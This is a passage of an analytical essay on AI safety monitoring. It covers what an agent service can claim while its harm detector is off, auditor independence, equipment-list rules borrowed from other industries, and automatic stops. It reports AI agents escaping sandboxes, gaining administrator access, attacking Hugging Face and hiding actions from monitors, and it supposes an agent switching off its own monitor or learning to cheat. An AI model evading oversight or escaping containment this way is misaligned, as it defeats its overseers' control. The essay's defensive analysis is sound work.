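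However, confidentiality can leave an auditor's public findings too vague to support a claim about monitoring. In the pilot, for example, METR could confirm that Anthropic had completed the checklist, but not whether the company had confirmed any particular assumption. The agreement between company and auditor should therefore guarantee in advance that the auditor may publish the scope, period, tests and result, and leave only the technical details to negotiation.

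### Who pays and who chooses

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it has no fee to lose by displeasing a company. Companies do give it access and free use of their models, and it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for the Hugging Face investigation. It also has a reason to avoid harsh reports, which might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of this while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It says this affected some judgement calls and that it stands by its conclusions.

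The companies also had some control over publication. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto METR's text, a power the ISA Working Group's guidance would rule out. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review was never published. METR wants future agreements to let the company only redact text.

Financial auditing suggests that it is tolerable for a company to pay its reviewers if its managers don't control who is appointed. Listed companies pay their own auditors, but in the United States a committee of independent directors has to hire and oversee them, and a public regulator inspects their work. These rules followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company. AI developers have few equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,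 which was set up to be independent of the company's investors, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thinks it should at least do so next time.

Control over the scope of a review probably matters more than whether the reviewer is paid. A paid auditor who could choose which days to sample and pull the scores directly would have found the agent service's disabled detector within an hour, while an unpaid reviewer restricted to the company's written answers might never have found it. After serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Similar access to a monitor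 would let reviewers read its live settings and plant an event without warning the team that runs the monitor.

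## What can be claimed while a monitor is off

The agent service can restore its claim about the detector by meeting the assessor's open condition. Meanwhile, the detector is off and customers still start 20,000 sessions a day, so the managers have to decide what they can truthfully claim now and whether that is enough to justify keeping the service running.

### What each weakness costs

A reviewer can estimate how much harm gets past a monitor from five numbers:

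uncaught harm = rate of harmful events × (1 − availability × coverage × detection rate × timely response)

Availability is the share of time the monitor is operating. This formula uses it as the share of harmful events that happen while the monitor is operating, and the two shares are equal if harmful events are spread evenly over time. Coverage is the share of events during operation that the monitor observes, the detection rate is the share of observed events that it flags, and timely response is the share of flagged events that somebody stops before they do serious damage.

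| State of the agent service | Availability | Coverage | Detection rate | Timely response | Uncaught harmful sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As documented | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Small shortfalls | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Same shortfalls, but half the harmful sessions arrive during outages | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Detector off | 0 | – | – | – | 2 |

With small shortfalls, the number of uncaught sessions a day is 2 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90), or 0.49. That is about five times the documented level, even though each of the four factors is at least 0.90. Raising the detection rate to 99% would reduce the number only to 0.43, while closing the gap in coverage would reduce it to 0.32.

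In the third row, the detector is still down only 2% of the time, but it crashes under heavy load, and attackers tend to send many sessions at once, so it is more likely to be down during an attack. Multiplying an ordinary uptime figure by the other factors would not account for this. Each factor has to be measured on the harmful events that remain after the earlier factors are applied. Planted events can help with this if testers also plant them at busy times.

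An average can also be misleading about the present state of the service. If the detector worked until 30 September and has been off since, its availability for the calendar year is 75%, and an average of 0.58 harmful sessions a day got through. But the daily rate was 0.1 until then and has been 2 since, so a customer starting a session in December faces the higher risk.

### Withdrawing the safety credit

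The argument for giving the detector no credit is short:

1. The company claims that no more than 0.1 harmful sessions a day get through, and its support for this is that the detector catches 95% of the two that occur.
2. The detector is not operating.
3. A detector that is not operating catches no sessions.
4. So the detector earns no safety credit at present, and the company's claim has lost its support.

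People may behave better when they believe a detector is running, but if the company disputes the third premise on this ground, it is relying on deterrence. It has offered no evidence for deterrence, and the effect would disappear once customers learned that the detector was off. Plans to turn the detector back on tomorrow could support a safety claim only from tomorrow.

With the detector off, the safety claim loses its support, but the service might still be safe. The disabled detector is what the American philosopher John Pollock called an undercutting defeater, a fact that removes the reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. To conclude that the service exceeds its acceptance threshold, the reviewer also needs to know that about two harmful sessions a day still occur. If the company counted them last month, the service is probably 20 times over its limit. If the figure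 is a year old and describes an earlier model, the true number could be 0.05 or 10 a day, and the company can't easily find out because the detector was its main way of counting.

A company that writes a safety case has accepted that it must show that the service is safe. It currently can't show this, so the uncertainty does not justify carrying on as before.

The reviewer should withdraw credit only for the monitoring that is not operating. If the detector is off for one interface that carries 30% of sessions, and works as documented for the rest, about 0.67 harmful sessions a day go undetected, 0.6 from the unmonitored interface and 0.07 from the others. The detector's old scores are still some evidence of how often the agent used to misbehave, but they do not reduce the current risk.

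### What the company could claim instead

The simplest replacement is a safety case that does not rely on the detector. The agent service would have to show that its training alone keeps harmful sessions down to 0.1 a day, or one in 200,000. Under the zero-miss formula, this would take about 600,000 sessions without a harmful one, which is a month of traffic. People would have to check every session without the detector, which would take 100,000 hours at ten minutes a session. This kind of case is realistic only if something else prevents most of the harm, such as blocking the agent's access to passwords.

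The company could also make a conditional claim: "The service will be within its limit once these checks pass." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a rule of this form for High-level models, which cannot be deployed until they have adequate safeguards. A conditional claim can be true of a monitor that nobody has built yet, so it does not permit operation until the checks pass. The checks therefore have to be specific. For the agent service, they might require that the live version and threshold match the test report, that every billed session has a score, and that a planted event reaches an engineer who stops it in time.

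In October 2026, three US agencies included a similar condition in the voluntary practices they published for training and evaluating highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that monitors, logging, limits on outside connections and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting agents after an incident, and should restart them only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

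OpenAI's return to training on 1 October followed roughly this pattern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access, set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough. METR and Redwood later reported other weaknesses from their pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. People outside the company still had to rely partly on OpenAI's word that the condition "once these checks pass" had been met.

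The assessor wants 30 days of scores matched to billing records, which the agent service can't produce without customers. To operate safely while it collects them, the company could narrow the service. At the present rate of one harmful session in 10,000, a service that accepted only 1,000 sessions a day would let through 0.1 harmful sessions a day even if the detector caught none of them. That meets the managers' limit, but each remaining customer would be no safer than before. Accepting fewer sessions doesn't reduce the harm per session, so a limit on that measure would force the company to restrict what the agent can do as well as how many people use it.

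According to OpenAI's August post, after the Hugging Face attack the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. A significant number of jobs with its Astra models were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense if that research is needed to justify restarting the rest.

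Finally, the company can temporarily replace the monitor with another safeguard, called a compensating measure. Reading random sessions would be almost useless, because staff who can read 50 of 20,000 sessions a day would find a harmful one about every 200 days. Asking customers to approve every login and deletion would do more. If they refused 80% of the harmful ones, 0.4 harmful sessions a day would remain, and also cutting usage to 5,000 sessions a day would reduce that to 0.1.

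This arrangement needs an expiry date, because customers who approve dozens of requests a day soon stop reading them. If they refused only half of the harmful requests by the third week, 0.25 harmful sessions a day would get through. An expiry date also helps prevent a temporary arrangement from lasting for years, as a restriction on Guam did. The expiry date works best if the service closes unless a named manager renews the arrangement, because people then have a reason to remember it.

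### Reactors, airlines and chemical plants

Other industries have long had rules for how long they may operate with a safeguard missing or untested. The licence of an American nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and the tests that operators must perform on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats an overdue test as a failure to meet the operating condition itself, so the operator may no longer assume that the equipment works, even if it does.

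Operators can extend a test interval by a quarter, so a test due every 31 days isn't overdue until nearly 39 days have passed. If they then discover that they missed a test, they get a further delay before they have to declare the condition unmet. In an industry proposal, Davis (2000) described this delay as 24 hours or the normal test interval, whichever was less. In 2002 the NRC approved a longer delay for the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, and the standard wording became 24 hours or the test interval, whichever is greater. An operator who waits more than 24 hours has to evaluate the risk.

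For a 31-day test, the change raised the longest delay allowed after discovery from one day to 31. The case for some delay is that most overdue tests find equipment that works, and that shutting down a reactor hurriedly has its own risks. When the NRC staff first accepted the 24-hour delay, in Generic Letter 87-09, they weighed the condition of the plant, the time needed to plan and perform the test, the availability of people and the safety significance of waiting. In its explanatory notes for the Crystal River reactor in Florida, the NRC warns operators not to use the delay as an "operational convenience" for lengthening test intervals.

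None of this applies to equipment that the operator knows is broken. For that equipment, the specifications set a repair deadline, often 72 hours for one of two redundant safety systems, and require a shutdown if the deadline is missed. If the agent service had only lost the record of October's planted event, allowing a day to run another would be reasonable. But its reviewer knows that the detector is off, so the company would be in the same position as an operator who knows a pump is broken.

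Airlines use a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. The FAA, the American regulator, approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline writes its own version, which can be stricter but not looser. Depending on the item, the airline commonly has three, ten or 120 days to repair it and may have to follow special procedures until then. An aircraft can't take off with a broken item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list. On typical lists, an aircraft may fly for a few days with a broken cockpit voice recorder, but only if the flight data recorder works.

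In process plants, engineers sometimes bypass a protective device to test or repair it. IEC 61511, which also governs proof tests, permits the plant to keep running only if a hazard analysis has found compensating measures that reduce the risk enough. American process-safety law similarly requires employers to correct deficient equipment before using it again, or to correct it promptly and take steps to keep the plant safe in the meantime. Staff at Buncefield kept filling a tank for almost three months while they waited for a new switch, and would have struggled to meet either rule.

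People in these industries write the rules before anything breaks. On the day of a failure, there are passengers at the gate or a customer waiting for fuel, and everyone present has a reason to think that one more day will do no harm. The agent service could write its own minimum equipment list on a quiet afternoon:

| Item not working | May the service run? | Condition | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
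| Pager for missed heartbeats | Yes | An engineer checks the count of scores every hour | 3 days |
| Detector on one interface | Yes | The company closes that interface | Until repaired |
| Night duty engineer | By day only | No session continues after 18.00 | 7 days |
| Detector on all interfaces | In reduced form | 5,000 sessions a day, with approval of logins and deletions | 14 days |

The time limits are guesses. The list also needs a rule against combining permissions. An hourly check of the scores makes up for a missing pager only while someone is on duty to do it, so the company couldn't use the first and third permissions together at night.

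### Layers that fail together

A company may reply that a missing monitor matters little because it is only an extra layer. In its November account of risk management, OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others help prevent harm or raise an alarm. This is good engineering, and the reviewer can test whether the monitor is an extra by setting its availability to zero in the safety case and checking that the service still meets its limit. For the agent service as documented, this change raises the risk twentyfold.

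Suppose the company had also built a filter that blocks forbidden logins and deletions and that, like the detector, misses 5% of harmful sessions. If the two failed independently, one harmful session in 400 would get past both. With the detector off, the filter alone would let through 0.1 harmful sessions a day, and the company could truthfully claim to be within its limit.

That claim fails if whatever stopped the detector also stopped the filter. Suppose both read the same copy of each session, and the copying fails 1% of the time. About one session in 80 would then get past both, five times as many as if the two layers failed independently. Most of the risk would come from the shared copy, so improving the detector or the filter would barely help.

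The NRC's guidance for inspecting tests directs nuclear inspectors to areas where one cause could disable several systems. It also directs them to equipment that an operator counts as working but has tested inadequately or failed to put back in position after a test. The switch at Buncefield, with its lever unlocked, had not been put back in position after a test.

The July attack at OpenAI showed how an agent might defeat several layers at once. Diario TI reports that the agents eventually gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An intruder with that much control might be able to alter the sandbox, the logs and the monitors together. The August post describes removing potentially vulnerable shared services and arranging network controls so that no single compromise opens a route to the internet. Those changes make the layers more independent, but the same post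 predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. That could make the layers less independent. If one family of models guards the network, reads the transcripts and grades the training, a blind spot in that family could weaken all three.

OpenAI's tests before it resumed training also indicate how much depends on monitoring when containment fails. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that none of the escape routes it found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors, which does not rule out hidden routes that are harder to use. In the escapes that occurred, monitoring was the remaining safeguard, so with the monitors off an agent could have left unobserved.

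### Proving a monitor before launch

Nobody can fully prove that a monitor works before launch, because live customer behavior differs from test data. Requiring complete proof in advance would prevent every new service from launching. The company can instead start at a scale where it would be acceptable for the monitor to fail completely, and grow as the evidence improves.

For the agent service, the limit of 0.1 uncaught harmful sessions a day determines how much harm the whole chain has to stop at each size. The zero-miss formula then gives the number of planted events the company must stop in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the chain stops that much.

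| Sessions a day | Harmful sessions a day | Share the chain must stop | Planted events stopped without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | None | None |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 80% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 90% | 29 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 95% | 59 |

In a month at the first stage, the company can check coverage, outages and false alarms across 30,000 sessions. Only about three of them would be harmful, which is too few to measure a detection rate, so the company has to use planted events to measure it. The whole scheme depends on the estimate that one session in 10,000 is harmful. If the company finds ten harmful sessions in the first month instead of three, it should recalculate every row before it expands.

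The company could also run the detector in shadow mode, which means running it on live sessions without letting its alerts stop anything. Engineers can then compare versions and adjust the threshold without interrupting customers. Shadow mode doesn't test the response to alerts, and the safety case can't count it as a safeguard, so another safeguard has to cover the risk in the meantime. Staff should still respond if they see the detector flag a break-in, but the safety case shouldn't rely on them to do so.

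OpenAI already releases its models in stages, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside customers get it. For Astra, it added a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. But some models pose risks before launch. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whatever the company's release plans, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that involved no customers.

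### When low-risk work goes unmonitored

Monitoring costs money, and a company might reasonably choose not to monitor an agent that reformats spreadsheets. If the work really is low-risk, the safety case can rely on that instead of on the monitor.

Suppose that in 15,000 of the agent service's 20,000 daily sessions, the agent has no passwords and can't delete anything, and that only one such session in a million is harmful. Leaving these sessions unmonitored would let through 0.015 harmful sessions a day. The other 5,000 sessions contain nearly all the harm, and a detector that caught 95% of it would miss 0.099 a day. The total of 0.114 is slightly over the limit, but a detection rate of 95.7% would bring it back down. With that small improvement in the detector, the company would save three quarters of its monitoring costs.

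The company can leave the "low-risk" sessions unmonitored only if it sorts sessions correctly. If 1% of the "low-risk" sessions have access to passwords, these 150 sessions add about 0.06 harmful ones a day, four times as many as the rest of the unmonitored group. So the company still has to check the permissions of every session, including those it doesn't read. This takes much less compute than having a model read the whole transcript, but the check has to run continuously, and a safety case that relies on it should treat it as a monitor.

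A low-risk label can also become outdated. In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all of Astra's tool use. The newly covered jobs could become riskier without changing, because the model doing them had become more capable. A company should review its exemptions whenever it changes the model.

### Stopping the work when the monitor stops

It is safest if work can't continue without its monitor. Many automatic stops don't ensure this. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A monitor that is off raises no alerts, so the timer would never start. Control Room has the same limitation because it acts only after "a decision to intervene", in OpenAI's words as reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le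 az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). With the monitor off, a person would have to notice something and make that decision.

To cover this case, the trigger has to be the absence of a signal. Under the federal practices published in October, operators should have shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. Control Room looks well suited to enforcing such a policy, because every research job already needs its permission to get output from a model. It could refuse permission unless the monitor had scored that job's activity within the past few minutes. Raj explains that OpenAI placed the stopping mechanism in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code changes too often to hold critical protections. A careless edit to a training script would not remove a rule placed in that software. The rule would not apply to a model running outside the system,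 and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for those.

OpenAI requires a safety case for each agent job. Collecting new evidence for every job would be slow, so a company might approve one case for a whole category of jobs, stating which monitor the category needs. Having approval lapse whenever that monitor stopped would connect the safety case to the running system. Someone would still have to make sure that each job was in the right category.

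Stopping an agent can leave harm under way. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a research process may keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, although it gets no more output from the model. A deletion script that the agent had already started could presumably run to the end. Stopping an agent that has moved only half of a customer's files can also do damage. For ordinary outages, the agent service would do better to refuse new sessions and bring open ones to a safe point. Airlines similarly consult their equipment lists before take-off rather than in the air.

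False stops are the main drawback of closing the service whenever the detector's heartbeat is lost. Suppose a network fault blocks the heartbeat of a working detector twice a month and takes 30 minutes to clear each time. Closing the service for these faults delays about 10,000 sessions a year. Suppose also that the detector really fails once a year and takes two days to repair, which delays another 40,000. If nobody would otherwise have noticed the failure for 92 days, the rule prevents about 175 harmful sessions and delays roughly 290 sessions for each one prevented. If a pager would have brought an engineer at once, the rule prevents only about four harmful sessions and delays about 13,000 sessions for each. A company with a reliable pager might then prefer to fall back on its reduced service instead of closing.

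Waiting before stopping the service prevents many false stops. If the service closed only after an hour without a heartbeat, none of the half-hour network faults would stop it, and a real failure would let through an extra 0.08 harmful sessions on average. That delay is reasonable if the detector fails at random, but not if an agent can switch the detector off, because the agent would then have an hour to act unmonitored. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found a related weakness at OpenAI, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The waiting time should be much shorter wherever the agent has any access to the monitor.

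Some stops cause so little disruption that errors hardly matter. OpenAI explained in July that its monitor for long tasks pauses a single session, and the user can continue if the alarm was false. Because the user deciding whether to continue also wants the task finished, this kind of pause is better suited to a suspicious command than to a suspected break-in.

Stopping a frontier training run costs far more. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage from its 11-day pause in September as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room terminates jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the system stops so few jobs that it catches little, or disrupts so much work that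 researchers will press for exceptions.

That pressure is the best argument for making the stop automatic. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but someone has to judge what is unacceptable, possibly while an expensive run is waiting. Under an automatic rule, the work stops first, and whoever wants to restart it has to produce the evidence. OpenAI's September guidelines would let any one of several senior managers veto a training run, and would make the run's managers answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. A company could apply the same veto to restarts.

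Before restarting a training run, the company also has to deal with what the model did while unmonitored. A model that learned to cheat during the gap may since have graded other models or written their training data, and repairing its monitor won't undo that. The September guidelines recommend tracking these downstream uses so that engineers can remove the effects of a misaligned model's output. They could then use the record to find everything the model produced during the gap and set it aside until somebody has checked it.
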